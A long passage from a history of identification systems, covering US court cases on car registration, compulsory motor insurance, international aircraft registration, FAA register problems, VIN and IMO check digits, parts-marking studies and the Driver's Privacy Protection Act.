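John Hendrick drove from his office in Washington into Maryland on 27 July 1910, less than a month after the state's new registration law took effect, and a justice of the peace fined him $15 for not having a Maryland certificate. The state charged $6, $12 or $18 a year, depending on horsepower, and spent what remained after administrative costs on roads. Hendrick argued in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hendrick v. Maryland* (1915) that the law discriminated against residents of the District of Columbia, burdened commerce between the states, and taxed his right to pass through Maryland.

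The Court held that cars were dangerous and "abnormally destructive to the ways themselves". A state could therefore require visitors to register and charge them a fee to use roads it had built at great expense. Maryland let motorists registered in their home states visit briefly for free, but did not extend this to residents of Washington, D.C. The Court would not hear Hendrick's complaint about this exclusion because he had not shown that he had obeyed even the law at home.

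Kane lived in New York, had registered his car there and held driving licences from both New York and New Jersey. Police arrested him in New Jersey on his way to Pennsylvania. He had not registered the car in New Jersey or appointed its secretary of state as his agent to receive lawsuits, as the law required of owners from other states. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916), his lawyers argued: "The right to use the streets is a natural right of every citizen". They said a legislature could not turn this right into a privilege. They also called the state's surplus from fees "pure profit" and said that only visitors had to submit to the courts in advance.

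Justice Brandeis rejected these objections. New Jersey could reasonably believe, "in view of the speed of the automobile and the habits of men", that people injured there needed to be able to sue there. Residents could already be sued in the state's courts, so the appointment merely put visitors on the same footing. He also saw nothing wrong with spending the fees on roads, and this revenue gave states a financial reason to find unregistered cars.

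Massachusetts later avoided the border paperwork that Kane's lawyers had objected to. Under a 1923 law, anyone from another state who drove there automatically appointed the registrar to accept lawsuits on their behalf, but only over road accidents. An injured person left the papers and $2 with the registrar. The driver also had to receive actual notice, so the injured person had to send a copy by registered mail and file the driver's signed receipt. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927), a claim against a Pennsylvania driver.

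These decisions let a state apply its own law to any car on its roads, whichever state had issued the plate, a power that ports rarely used against ships. Many states nonetheless agreed to accept each other's registrations for short visits, and New Jersey had joined them by the time Kane lost his case.

### Insurance gives the number some money behind it

A pedestrian who traced the owner and won in court might still get nothing if the owner was poor. According to *Compulsory Insurance*, a 1926 newspaper report in Papers Past, only a quarter of America's 20 million motor vehicles were insured.

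According to Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, the state had been discussing the problem since 1919. One commission preferred to give the injured person a claim on the car itself, partly because it feared that insured drivers would cause more injuries. The legislature chose insurance in 1925. From 1 January 1927, the registrar could not register most vehicles without an insurer's certificate of cover for injuries to other people, up to $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident. Owners could instead provide a bond or a deposit, but hardly any did.

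The law turned the registration office into a checkpoint. Without insurance an owner could not get a plate, and without a plate the car could not lawfully go on the road. Several details made this hard to get round:

- The policy covered anyone who drove with the owner's express or implied consent, so the victim did not have to show that the owner had been at the wheel.
- If the owner had lied to get the policy or had broken its terms, the insurer still had to pay the victim. It could then try to recover the money from the owner.
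- An insurer that wanted to cancel had to give at least fifteen days' notice and send a copy to the registrar.

Motoring groups disliked the scheme. The American Automobile Association said it would encourage recklessness and was unfair to people who could already pay for damage. In early 1927, a second report titled *Compulsory Insurance*, in Papers Past, quoted the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which opposed burdening motorists without a clear public benefit. By then, legislators in 21 states had introduced bills of their own. In 1928, a New York correspondent in Papers Past's *A Compulsory Law* called the Massachusetts law a failure because careful drivers had become "slipshod" once they knew an insurer would pay. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since insurers had their own reasons to dislike a law that made them pay claims an ordinary policy would have excluded.

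The law lasted anyway. Opponents failed twice in 1925 to put it to a popular vote, and Blanchard, writing in 1936, thought repeal highly improbable. Massachusetts still ties registration to insurance, and the registrar may revoke a registration without a hearing if the insurance lapses.

The Road Traffic Act 1930 made insurance against injuring other people compulsory in Britain. It also abolished the 20 mph speed limit for private cars, giving motorists what Montagu had asked for in 1903, but Parliament brought back a limit for built-up areas a few years later.

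## From 1919: aircraft are registered by treaty

On 13 October 1919, less than sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, governments signed a treaty in Paris that settled how they would treat one another's aircraft. American states had to settle the same question for cars case by case.

An aeroplane could cross a border in minutes. Louis Blériot had flown from France to England in 1909, and a purely French number would have been of little use to an English constable trying to find the owner. Governments had also seen foreign aircraft attack their cities in the First World War, and they wanted control of the air above them. Article 1 of the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), usually called the Paris Convention, recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air space above its territory, so a government could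 set terms for any aircraft entering it.

The timing also helped. There were few aircraft and few places to land them, so no large group of owners resisted the scheme as some motorists had. The diplomats were already in Paris for the peace conference. A sub-commission of the conference agreed the text, according to the U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919), which prints a draft from that September.

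### One nationality, painted on the wings

Under the treaty, an aircraft had the nationality of the state whose register listed it, and only one state at a time could validly register it. A member state could let an aircraft fly over its territory only if a member state had registered it or it had a special, temporary permit. An unregistered aircraft had no right to cross a border, whereas the owner of an unregistered British ship lost the privileges of the flag.

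Under Annex A of the draft, each aircraft's mark was one capital letter for the country, a hyphen and four capital letters for the aircraft. G stood for the British Empire and N for the United States. Portugal, Romania and Uruguay shared the letter C, so the next letter had to distinguish them. Each group of four needed at least one vowel, probably so that it could be pronounced, because the five letters were also the aircraft's radio call sign. Owners had to paint the mark in black on white on the top of the upper wings, the underside of the lower wings and both sides of the fuselage. On the wings, the letters had to fill four-fifths of the distance from front edge to back edge, up to 2.5 metres.

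The aircraft also carried a metal plate with the owner's name and address, much like the plates that the Paris police had required on cars in 1893. A certificate aboard gave the maker's number, the aircraft's usual station and the owner's details. The crew recorded their names and route in a journey log, so an investigator who had identified the aircraft could also find out who had been flying it, whereas car registers of the time named only the owner.

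Every month, each state sent the others copies of its new and cancelled registrations. It also had to ensure that aircraft bearing its mark followed the rules of the air wherever they flew, and to prosecute people who broke those rules. A mark could therefore be traced to an owner and to a government that had to enforce the rules.

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and had no national register until President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Under the Act, the secretary of commerce registered aircraft, rated their airworthiness and licensed pilots, and it was illegal to fly an unregistered American aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce. Aircraft makers and the first airlines had lobbied for federal rules because the public and insurers were wary of flying. Like New York's motorists in 1901, they accepted registration for the benefits that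 came with it. American aircraft used the letter N although the country was outside the treaty.

The Chicago Convention of 7 December 1944 replaced the Paris treaty and still governs civil aviation. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) gives the official text, in which the registration rules take up five short articles:

- An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17).
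- It cannot be validly registered in two states at once, though it may move from one register to another (Article 18).
- Each state registers aircraft under its own laws (Article 19).
- Every aircraft on an international flight bears its nationality and registration marks (Article 20).
- A state must tell any other member, on demand, who owns a particular aircraft on its register (Article 21).

The technical details are in Annex 7, first adopted in 1949 by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created. An aircraft's nationality mark comes from the radio call signs allotted to its country of registration. Aircraft must also carry a fireproof plate bearing their marks, normally near the main entrance, which can help investigators identify a burnt wreck.

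### From the mark to the owner

Suppose a light aircraft flies dangerously low over a beach in Normandy and a walker reads G-ABCD on its side. The G means it is registered in the United Kingdom. The French police can look up the other four letters in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's register, and if they need more than it publishes, the French government can ask the UK for the ownership details under Article 21.

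An American mark such as N12345 has no hyphen but works the same way. The N shows that the aircraft is registered with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the largest civil aircraft register in the world. According to the Government Accountability Office's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), the FAA's website shows an aircraft's make, model, serial number and registration status, along with the owner's name and address. *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026) reports that since March 2025 private owners have been able to ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from its websites.

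The FAA's register lists owners, not operators, so the person in it may not have been flying. But an owner must keep up-to-date information on who operates the aircraft and where. According to GAO, the FAA expects certain owners to answer within five business days when it asks who the operator and crew were on a given date. Britain requires a car's keeper to name the driver for much the same purpose.

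### Airports and the choice of register

A state may require any aircraft entering its territory to land at and depart from a customs airport. Under Article 16 of the Chicago Convention, officials there may search the aircraft and inspect its papers. Air traffic controllers provide a second check. Pilots need their clearance to enter busy airspace, and the pilot of a private aircraft commonly gives its registration as a call sign. These checks are weaker for small aircraft that avoid large airports. GAO cites a 2018 assessment by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which found that cocaine traffickers were increasingly using private aircraft and secondary airports.

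The Paris Convention originally left owners little choice of register. An aircraft had to belong wholly to nationals of the state that registered it, and a company could register one only if its president and at least two-thirds of its directors were from that state. A 1929 protocol amended these rules, and the Chicago Convention left eligibility to national law, so a government can now open its aircraft register to foreigners, as Panama did for ships. Bermuda and several other small jurisdictions have done so.

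Even so, an owner gains less from a lax aircraft register than from a lax ship register. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, other states must accept a certificate of airworthiness only if it was issued under standards that meet the international minimum, so an aircraft from a register with poor inspections may be unable to fly abroad. Many foreign owners and lenders prefer the American register, partly for its high safety standards as well as its low fee, according to GAO.

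Which state registers an aircraft also matters in a crisis. In March 2022, after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of several hundred aircraft that Russian airlines were flying, because it could no longer oversee their safety. Russia also entered many of them on its own register, despite the rule against dual registration. The airlines then kept most of them away from foreign airports where the leasing companies might have seized them.

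### A third of the records are wrong

Requiring a register by treaty does not keep its entries up to date. In 2010, the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate and that many of the aircraft were probably no longer eligible for American registration. Owners were supposed to report a sale, a scrapping or a change of address, and somebody had to report an owner's death, but many people did not, and the FAA could not correct a record unless someone wrote in.

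The cause was largely the design of the registration system. According to NBAA (2010), an association of companies that use business aircraft, registrations had no expiry date. If an owner scrapped an aircraft and did not report it, the number could stay on the register for years. The FAA's new rule ended all registrations made before 1 October 2010 in stages over three years and required owners to register again. Each new registration lasted three years, and if the owner did not renew it, the FAA would cancel the number.

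By 2018 the register held 294,221 aircraft, about 63,000 fewer than in 2010. The purge was probably the main reason, though some aircraft would have left the register anyway. FAA officials told GAO that renewal had revealed unreported sales and scrappings. But in 2018 Congress voted to lengthen the registration period for private, noncommercial aircraft to seven years, and GAO warned that this could reduce the benefit of renewal. The FAA adopted seven-year registrations in January 2023.

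Renewal did not clear out every bad entry. About 25,000 owners' addresses, or 9%, did not match the Postal Service's records in 2018. GAO also found five aircraft whose registrations the FAA had revoked in 1971 but did not remove from the register until 2019. The FAA had sent the removal notices to the original address, and the post office returned them.

### Applicants vouch for themselves

GAO also found entries that had been false from the beginning, rather than out of date, because FAA staff checked that an application was complete and consistent but not whether it was true. The applicant signed a statement of citizenship and sent in a bill of sale and $5. The FAA did not ask for a date of birth or a driving licence number. Similarly, officers keeping the English ship register of 1696 recorded an owner's oath without inspecting the ship.

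One applicant registered an aircraft to a limited liability company and named two members, a victim of identity theft and "John Doe". The registration stood for about a year, until investigators looking into aircraft abroad contacted the victim, who had never owned an aircraft. In another case, a struggling aircraft broker forged signatures to register more than 20 aircraft and used the certificates to get a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners could not fly for two years because the register showed the broker's name.

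Congress had tried to prevent this in 1988, when it told the FAA to require a driving licence number from individuals and a tax number from companies. The FAA proposed such a rule in 1990 but withdrew it in 2005, partly because buyers and lenders relied on public records, and it would have had to restrict access to them if they contained personal numbers. Restricting access would have been a real drawback, but the FAA could have avoided it by keeping the numbers in a separate file open only to investigators.

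Money was another obstacle. The registration fee had been $5 since 1964, when $5 was worth about $41 in 2019 dollars by GAO's estimate. It did not cover even the existing paperwork for about 71,000 applications a year. Lenders relied on the certificates for aircraft worth millions of dollars, but nobody was paying for the checks.

### Owners behind trusts and companies

American law reserves registration mainly for citizens and permanent residents. To register as a citizen, a company must be under the actual control of Americans, who must also hold at least 75% of its voting interest. As in the Paris treaty, its president and two-thirds of its directors must be nationals. Foreign owners who want an N-number can use a trust, in which one person holds property for another's benefit. GAO counted four structures that can conceal the person who ultimately owns and controls an aircraft. The categories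 overlap, and every figure except the first is an estimate.

| Structure | Aircraft in 2018 | How it can hide the owner |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 54,549 | The public entry names the company and not the people who own it |
| Likely shell company | 2,300 | The company has little or no business of its own |
| Noncitizen trust | 3,300 | An American trustee is the legal owner, while foreigners hold most of the benefit |
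| Voting trust | 4,200 | An American trustee holds the votes that belong to foreign shareholders |

Each of these is lawful, and people use them for ordinary reasons such as tax, leasing and finance. The FAA allowed the trusts partly because foreign investors were financing more aircraft in the 1970s. GAO complained that they also suited people with something to hide. In one case, a bank acted as trustee for a company in the British Virgin Islands that used a post office box in Switzerland. The signatures on the trust agreement were illegible and had no printed names beside them. The aircraft's real owner was a wealthy foreigner, who gave it up to the US government in 2019 under a settlement that made no finding of wrongdoing.

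Some companies also gave the address of a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on behalf of others. More than 3,220 registrations shared one such address. A foreign government seized one aircraft on drug charges, flew it for nearly a year and crashed it. When the FAA tried to contact the owner, the agent refused every letter. A drugs investigator told GAO that in two cases he had never been able to identify the owner. The aircraft's number and its entry in the register were valid throughout, but they led only to an agent that had no duty to know its client.

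GAO found more than 17,000 registrations with at least one warning sign, such as an agent's address or a link to a sanctioned person. About 90% of them had only one, and GAO stressed that a warning sign does not prove fraud. The figure is better read as a count of registrations worth checking. GAO did the analysis, largely with the FAA's own data, to show how the agency could look for such signs itself. However, the FAA stored most trust and shareholder records as scanned images, which made them hard to analyse.

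### Changes since 2020

The FAA accepted all 15 of GAO's recommendations but has been slow to carry them out. GAO testified in April 2024 that the FAA had dealt with three. GAO later marked a fourth as complete, after the FAA made its ownership files searchable. The eleven still open include verifying applicants' eligibility, recording everyone who owns more than a quarter of an aircraft held through a private company, and raising the fee.

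The main practical change is an online registration system that the FAA launched in December 2022. An outside service checks the details an individual submits, but the FAA's system permanently keeps only the name, the physical address and the statement of citizenship. The check should make it harder to register an aircraft as John Doe. It does much less to identify an American company's foreign owner, since the company's own details may be genuine.

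The Corporate Transparency Act could have filled that gap. It required many companies, including many LLCs that hold aircraft, to give the Treasury the names, birth dates and addresses of their real owners. Ryan (2026) reported in *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* that the Treasury suspended most of this requirement in March 2025 and made the exemption for American companies permanent on 14 August 2026. The Treasury also plans to delete the information it has collected on Americans. An investigator who traces an N-number to an American LLC will have to look for the owner in bank records or demand the name from the company's lawyers.

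## 1919 to 2004: permanent numbers answer theft and renaming

If a thief moves a number plate to another car, the police trace that car to the wrong keeper. An owner can easily rename a ship by repainting the name, and an owner who also changes its flag gets a new official number. During the twentieth century, governments responded to both problems by introducing permanent numbers for the car or hull itself.

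### Stolen cars cross state lines

In the United States, the pressure for permanent numbers came from theft. By 1919 a thief could drive a car into the next state in an hour or two. According to NAAA, the car auctioneers' association, this seriously hampered police near the border, whose authority ended at the state line. Insurers paid for many of the losses. Congressman Leonidas Dyer complained in a speech that owners of cheaper cars were finding it hard to get theft insurance, according to the motoring history blog Automobile and American Life (2014). The Dyer Act, which the Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft* dates to 29 October 1919, made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across a state line.

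To convict anyone, a prosecutor had to show that a car found in Ohio, for example, was the one that had disappeared from Indiana. Thieves changed the license plates, so the best evidence was usually the number that the maker had stamped on the engine. Thieves also filed off these numbers and punched in new ones. States made that a crime, and police laboratories learned to recover the original digits by etching the metal with acid.

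Engines also wear out, and an owner who honestly replaced one ended up with a car that no longer matched its papers. A changed engine number therefore did not prove theft, and even an intact number identified only the engine. From the mid-1950s, American carmakers gave each vehicle its own number, but each company used its own format, so a clerk copying a number could not easily tell whether it was the right length.

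### Seventeen characters

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, introduced a standard vehicle identification number (VIN) from model year 1981. Its rule requires the manufacturer to assign 17 characters to each vehicle and forbids two vehicles to share a number within 60 years (NHTSA, 2016). The opening characters identify the manufacturer and the type of vehicle, the next few describe features such as the body and engine, and later ones give the model year, the factory and the vehicle's place in the production run. The letters I, O and Q never appear because people mistake them for 1 and 0.

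The manufacturer must put the VIN on a part that is not meant to be removed, or on a plate permanently fixed to such a part. On a car, the VIN must be readable through the windscreen by someone standing outside next to the left-hand pillar. Importers and firms that alter vehicles must keep the original maker's VIN, so a car can move to another country and keep the same number.

The rule's stated purpose is to make vehicle information easier to retrieve and recalls more accurate, with no mention of theft. The focus on recalls probably helped, because carmakers themselves need good records to find every vehicle with a faulty part. Manufacturer codes later began to run short, and after a petition from the engineering society SAE International, NHTSA's *Vehicle Identification Number Requirements* (2008) changed the format so that it would last at least another 30 years.

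### The ninth character

The ninth character is a check digit, which a computer can work out from the other 16. Take the VIN 1M8GDM9AXKP042788. Each digit counts as itself, and each letter has a value from 1 to 9 that the rule lays down (A and J are both 1, for example). Each position also has a weight. The calculation multiplies value by weight:

| Position | Character | Value | Weight | Product |
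|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | M | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | G | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | D | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | M | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | X | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | K | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 11 | P | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

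The products add up to 351. Dividing by 11 gives 31, with a remainder of 10. The remainder is the check digit, but 10 is written as X because it would take up two places. The ninth character of this VIN is X, so the number passes the check.

Suppose a clerk swaps the 2 and the 7 near the end and types 1M8GDM9AXKP047288. The products now add up to 356, which leaves a remainder of 4. The ninth character should then be 4, but it is X, so the computer can reject the entry. Because 11 is a prime number larger than any of the weights or values, the test catches any error in one character that changes its value. It misses a J typed in place of a 1, because the two have the same value.

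The check digit does not prevent forgery. The weights and values used to calculate it are public, so anyone can invent the other 16 characters and calculate the ninth. A thief can also skip the calculation and copy the VIN of a legitimate car of the same model, which passes the test because it is genuine. A digital signature, which several designs for AI agents use, is harder to fake because making one requires a secret key.

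### Marking the doors and bonnets

Thieves could also get round the VIN through chop shops, which dismantled stolen cars and sold the parts to repairers. According to the Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle Theft Prevention Statutes*, wings, doors and bonnets carried no identification numbers, and police found them nearly impossible to identify as stolen once they were off the car.

Congress responded with the Motor Vehicle Theft Law Enforcement Act of 1984. The resulting standard required makers of car lines with high theft rates to put the VIN on the engine, the transmission and 12 body parts, starting with model year 1987. Manufacturers opposed the bill, and the Reagan administration sent one official to speak for it and another to speak against it. Automobile and American Life (2015) recounts that Diane Steed, NHTSA's deputy administrator, objected to "$100 million worth of regulatory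 burdens" on an industry that was short of cash. In 1991 NHTSA put the cost much lower, at $4.14 a car, or $15.4 million a year.

Marking car parts was cheap partly because manufacturers could use adhesive labels on the body parts. The labels had to tear if somebody peeled them off and leave a trace on the metal. Manufacturers could also apply to fit an antitheft device to a limited number of car lines instead of marking their parts.

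### Did it reduce theft?

NHTSA first tried to answer this in *Auto Theft and Recovery* (1991), which drew on more than 5 million FBI records from 1984 to 1988. It compared car lines of model years 1987 and 1988 with their predecessors of 1985 and 1986. The theft rate rose by 3.4% for marked lines and 13.5% for unmarked lines. But thefts of the less popular targets had already been rising faster for several years, and once NHTSA adjusted for that trend, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

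The data also had a serious weakness, because the FBI recorded that a car was stolen but not why. Nobody expected labels on car parts to deter joyriders, and NHTSA estimated that thieves took only 10 to 16% of stolen cars for their parts. Even a large drop in thefts for chop shops could therefore have been hard to see in the total. Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen asked the government to end the programme. Police and insurers wanted it to cover more vehicles. NHTSA recommended keeping it with minor changes. It also tested ways to peel off the labels and found one that removed every trace.

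Two independent criminologists were doubtful too. In *Car Chopping, Parts Marking and the Motor Vehicle Theft Law Enforcement Act*, Harris and Clarke (1991) used official, insurance and industry data to study the scheme and found that marking had a limited deterrent effect. They also found that the high-theft models were no more likely than others to be in collisions, though one would expect those cars to crash more if demand for spare parts had been driving the thefts. They suggested that NHTSA consider marking the whole existing fleet and do more research.

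NHTSA had data up to 1995 when it published *Auto Theft and Recovery* (1998), but it still could not reliably estimate the effect of marking on theft. Congress had chosen the most-stolen models for marking, and a model that has an unusually bad year for theft will probably do better the next year whether or not anyone marks it (regression to the mean). NHTSA tried to allow for this and found that marked cars had a theft rate as much as 20% lower than expected when they were new, but the effect seemed to have vanished by the time they were two years old.

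NHTSA thought the most likely reason was that professional thieves had learned to remove both the labels and the trace underneath. Some also counterfeited the labels. In one case, a thief had replaced the VIN plate on a dashboard and put fake labels with the same false number on the major parts.

Marking cost $4.92 a car by 1995, so it needed to prevent only about 2% of thefts to pay for itself, and NHTSA believed it had quite possibly done so at times. One American manufacturer fitted an antitheft device as standard, and thefts of the cars that had it fell by 70% at once and stayed down. NHTSA pointed out that the two measures do different jobs, since a device makes a car harder to steal and a mark helps to convict the thief, but marking still compares poorly as a deterrent.

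The most ambitious study came from the consultancy Abt Associates, working for the Justice Department. Rhodes, Johnston and McMullen (1999), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Automobile Parts Marking on Preventing Theft*, followed high-theft models in each state from 1984 to 1995. Because the share of marked cars on the road rose at different speeds for different models, they could ask whether a model's theft rate fell as that share rose. The answer depended heavily on what else they put into the equation:

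| What the model takes into account | Estimated thefts per 100,000 marked cars |
|---|---|
| Marking alone | 158 fewer |
| Also antitheft devices, age of cars, crime rates and population | 33 fewer |
| Also the theft rate of cars that were never marked | 165 fewer |
| A trend over time instead of that theft rate | 198 more |

Rhodes and colleagues called the last result nonsense, since a label cannot attract thieves, and blamed a badly specified model. When they included both the time trend and the theft rate of unmarked cars, the estimate favoured marking again. They are probably right that marking does not cause theft. However, a small change in the equation can move the estimate to 198 extra thefts, so the method is not a good basis for confidence in the 33 either.

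The economic case used the lowest of the favourable figures. Preventing 33 thefts a year at $6,000 each would save $198,000, while marking 100,000 cars at $5 each costs about $50,000 a year if the cars last ten years. Preventing about eight thefts a year would be enough to break even. This is a fairly strong argument for a cheap measure, but it assumes that marking reduces the total number of thefts. NHTSA had warned that thieves might move on to unmarked cars. If they did, the gap in theft rates between marked and unmarked models would widen even though just as many cars were stolen.

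Abt's researchers interviewed 47 auto theft investigators, and nearly three-quarters of the 40 in big cities and state agencies said that the labels helped them arrest chop shop owners and thieves. They were about evenly split on whether the labels deterred anyone. Their main complaint was that the labels came off too easily, and investigators then could not trace the part to an owner.

### The marking rule after 2004

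In 1992 Congress had reversed the burden of proof by requiring NHTSA to extend marking to the remaining cars unless the Attorney General found that doing so would not substantially inhibit chop shops and theft. In July 2000 the Attorney General reported that the evidence did not support such a finding, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Theft Prevention Standard* (2004) extended the requirement from September 2006. Volkswagen complained that the Attorney General's conclusion rested largely on anecdotes from a few police organisations. NHTSA pointed to the Abt study but also replied that the law had never required proof that marking worked. That was a sound reading of the statute, but it did little to answer Volkswagen's objection about the evidence.

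NHTSA had a better argument, based on how police use the marks. A door without a label is a reason to investigate if every door should have one, but it may be innocent if only some cars are labeled. For this reason, NHTSA also covered light trucks that shared most of their major parts with the newly marked vehicles. Cars with approved antitheft devices could still be exempt, which left a gap in coverage, and the agency did not require a more permanent kind of mark.

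### A ship keeps its number

Shipping had a similar problem. A ship with a bad record could change owner, name and country of registration, and would then look like a different vessel to a port officer in the new country.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a permanent ship number on 19 November 1987. In the resolution, published the following January, IMO (1988) gave the prevention of maritime fraud as one purpose of the number. IMO used the number that Lloyd's Register, the successor to the underwriters' book of the 1760s, already gave each ship when it was built or first entered in the register, and put the initials "IMO" in front. The register listed more than 76,000 merchant ships. A port officer who suspected that the number on a certificate was false could check it with Lloyd's Register, IMO or the flag state.

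The scheme was voluntary at first, and its text avoided liability and civil law, which must have made it easier for shipowning countries to accept. An amendment to the convention on safety at sea made the number compulsory from 1 January 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tons and cargo ships of at least 300. According to IMO, the number stays the same for the ship's life, even if the flag, name, owner or type of ship changes.

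An IMO number has seven digits, and the last is a check digit that is simpler than the VIN's. For 9074729, multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2:

(9 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (7 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 63 + 0 + 35 + 16 + 21 + 4 = 139

The total, 139, ends in 9, as does the number. This test is weaker than the one for cars. If someone miscopied the number as 9054729, it would still pass, because the total would be 129, which also ends in 9. IMO's specimen number, 8712345, fails because its total is 128, so its last digit should be 8.

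### Painted on the hull

Until 2004, an officer would usually have found a ship's number in its papers. In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a diplomatic conference on maritime security decided that ships must display the number. New ships had to do so from 1 July 2004, and existing ones from their next scheduled dry-docking.

British rules for permanent numbers demand much more than painting a name on a ship. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 660 (M) Special measures to enhance maritime safety for merchant ships* (2024) requires a steel ship's number to be raised from the metal, cut into it or punched into it, because paint alone does not satisfy the law. The characters must be at least 200 mm high, in a contrasting colour, on the stern, the sides or the superstructure. A second set goes inside the ship, such as on an engine room bulkhead. Passenger ships can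 carry the outer mark on a horizontal surface visible from the air. If the number is missing, the company, the owner and the master each commit an offence.

Ports enforced the rule. MarineLink's *Reminder re IMO ship identification number* (2004) reported that, from the same July, ships covered by the rule had to give their number when applying to enter Hong Kong waters, with a declaration that it was permanently marked on the ship. This applied even if the shipowner had chosen a lax flag state.

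Ships on international voyages, apart from cargo ships under 500 gross tons, must also carry a Continuous Synopsis Record. It lists every change of name, flag, owner and classification society, and it stays aboard when the ship is sold. If a tanker has had four names under three flags, its current certificate of registry may show only the latest name and flag, but the synopsis record shows all four names, provided nobody has tampered with it.

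### Numbers for owners

The ship's number identifies only the ship, so IMO (2004) created a separate permanent number for companies and registered owners. It became compulsory on 1 January 2009. The operator and the registered owner each need one, because they are usually different firms and either may be liable. When two companies merge, the scheme's administrator normally keeps the larger company's number and retires the other.

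The owner number is a much weaker identifier than the hull number, because an owner can form a new company for a small fee and apply for a new number, while building a new hull takes a shipyard and many months. Linking the new company to the old one takes the same kind of investigation as tracing the foreigners behind an American aircraft trust.

IMO has since tightened the records. IMO (2025) merged the ship and owner schemes and introduced checks by flag states. Under IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), the data company S&P Global issues the numbers and sends each flag state a list of its ships every 30 June. If two states register the same ship, its status becomes "unknown". An applicant must name the shipbuilder, with contact details. Officially, nobody can reuse a deleted number, although some owners have used scrapped ships' numbers without permission. Under the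 2026 procedures, a number does not define a ship's status, which depends on the certificates from its flag state.

### A changeable mark over a permanent number

Cars and ships ended up with much the same design, and aircraft have a version of it as well.

| | Public mark, which can change | Permanent number | Who issues the permanent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Number plate | VIN | The manufacturer |
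| Ship | Name, flag and home port | IMO number | Lloyd's Register at first, now S&P Global |
| Aircraft | Nationality and registration marks | Maker's serial number | The manufacturer |

The plate and the VIN each make up for a weakness in the other. A plate has to be large enough for a pedestrian to read from the pavement, and an authority has to be able to replace it if somebody steals it or the car moves to another state. Both requirements make the plate easy to swap. The VIN can be as small as 4 mm high because the people who read it are standing next to a stationary car. It never needs replacing, so the maker can attach it as firmly as the law requires.

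The register links each plate to a VIN, so a police officer who stops a car can look up the plate and compare the VIN on record with the one behind the windscreen. A thief who has swapped the plates now needs to alter the VIN too, and on later cars the labels on the doors and bonnet as well. No single mark is hard to fake, but the thief has to make them all match, and one mismatch is enough to alert a buyer, insurer or body shop. The marks only help if someone checks them, and in 1998 NHTSA was still urging insurers and motor vehicle departments to routinely check used parts and cars that came in for new titles.

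Timing also matters. In the 1690s, English customs officers relied on the word of owners who stood to gain from a false entry. A carmaker assigns a VIN before the car has an owner and has nothing to gain by giving two cars the same number. A thief then has to alter an existing number, and a shipowner who wants a clean record has to explain to S&P Global which yard built the ship.

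## 1989 to 2026: owners fight to hide who they are

On 18 July 1989, an obsessed fan shot and killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles flat. He had hired a detective agency, which found her address in the records of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *California Limits License-Records Access*, anyone in any state could at the time see driver's licence and car registration records for a small fee.

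California's governor soon ordered the DMV to restrict access. Businesses that used the records heavily would have to register and give a reason, and anyone else would have to wait ten days. Motorists who went to court over number plates in the 1900s had mostly complained that the law singled them out. By 1989 nearly every American adult drove, and people argued instead about who could look up drivers' records.

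### Congress closes the register

*The Drivers Privacy Protection Act*, a guide from the privacy organisation EPIC, describes Schaeffer's murder as a prominent example of the abuses that led to this federal law. Members of Congress also heard about thieves in Iowa who wrote down the plates of expensive cars, got the owners' addresses from the state and burgled their homes. States had a financial reason to leave the records open. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from selling them.

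The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 took effect three years after it passed. Its text, in the United States Code's *Prohibition on Release and Use of Certain Personal Information* (2023), forbids a state's motor vehicle department to knowingly release anyone's name, address, telephone number or photograph unless the request fits one of 14 permitted uses. Accidents, driving offences and licence status are outside the ban. The permitted uses include:

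- the work of police, courts and other government agencies
- vehicle safety, theft and recalls
- lawsuits, including serving papers and investigating a possible claim
- insurers' investigations of claims and fraud, and their pricing
- telling owners that somebody has towed their car
- research that neither publishes the details nor uses them to contact anyone

Somebody hurt by a hit-and-run driver can therefore still find out who owns the car, much as DVLA releases a keeper's details to people with "reasonable cause". Originally, a state could also sell its list to marketing companies if it had given drivers a chance to opt out. In 1999 Congress required the driver's express consent instead. A year later it added stricter rules for photographs, social security numbers and medical information.

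If someone knowingly misuses a person's details, the victim can sue for at least $2,500 without having to prove a loss that large. A state department that persistently breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day. Most companies that resell the information must record who received it and why, and keep that record for five years.

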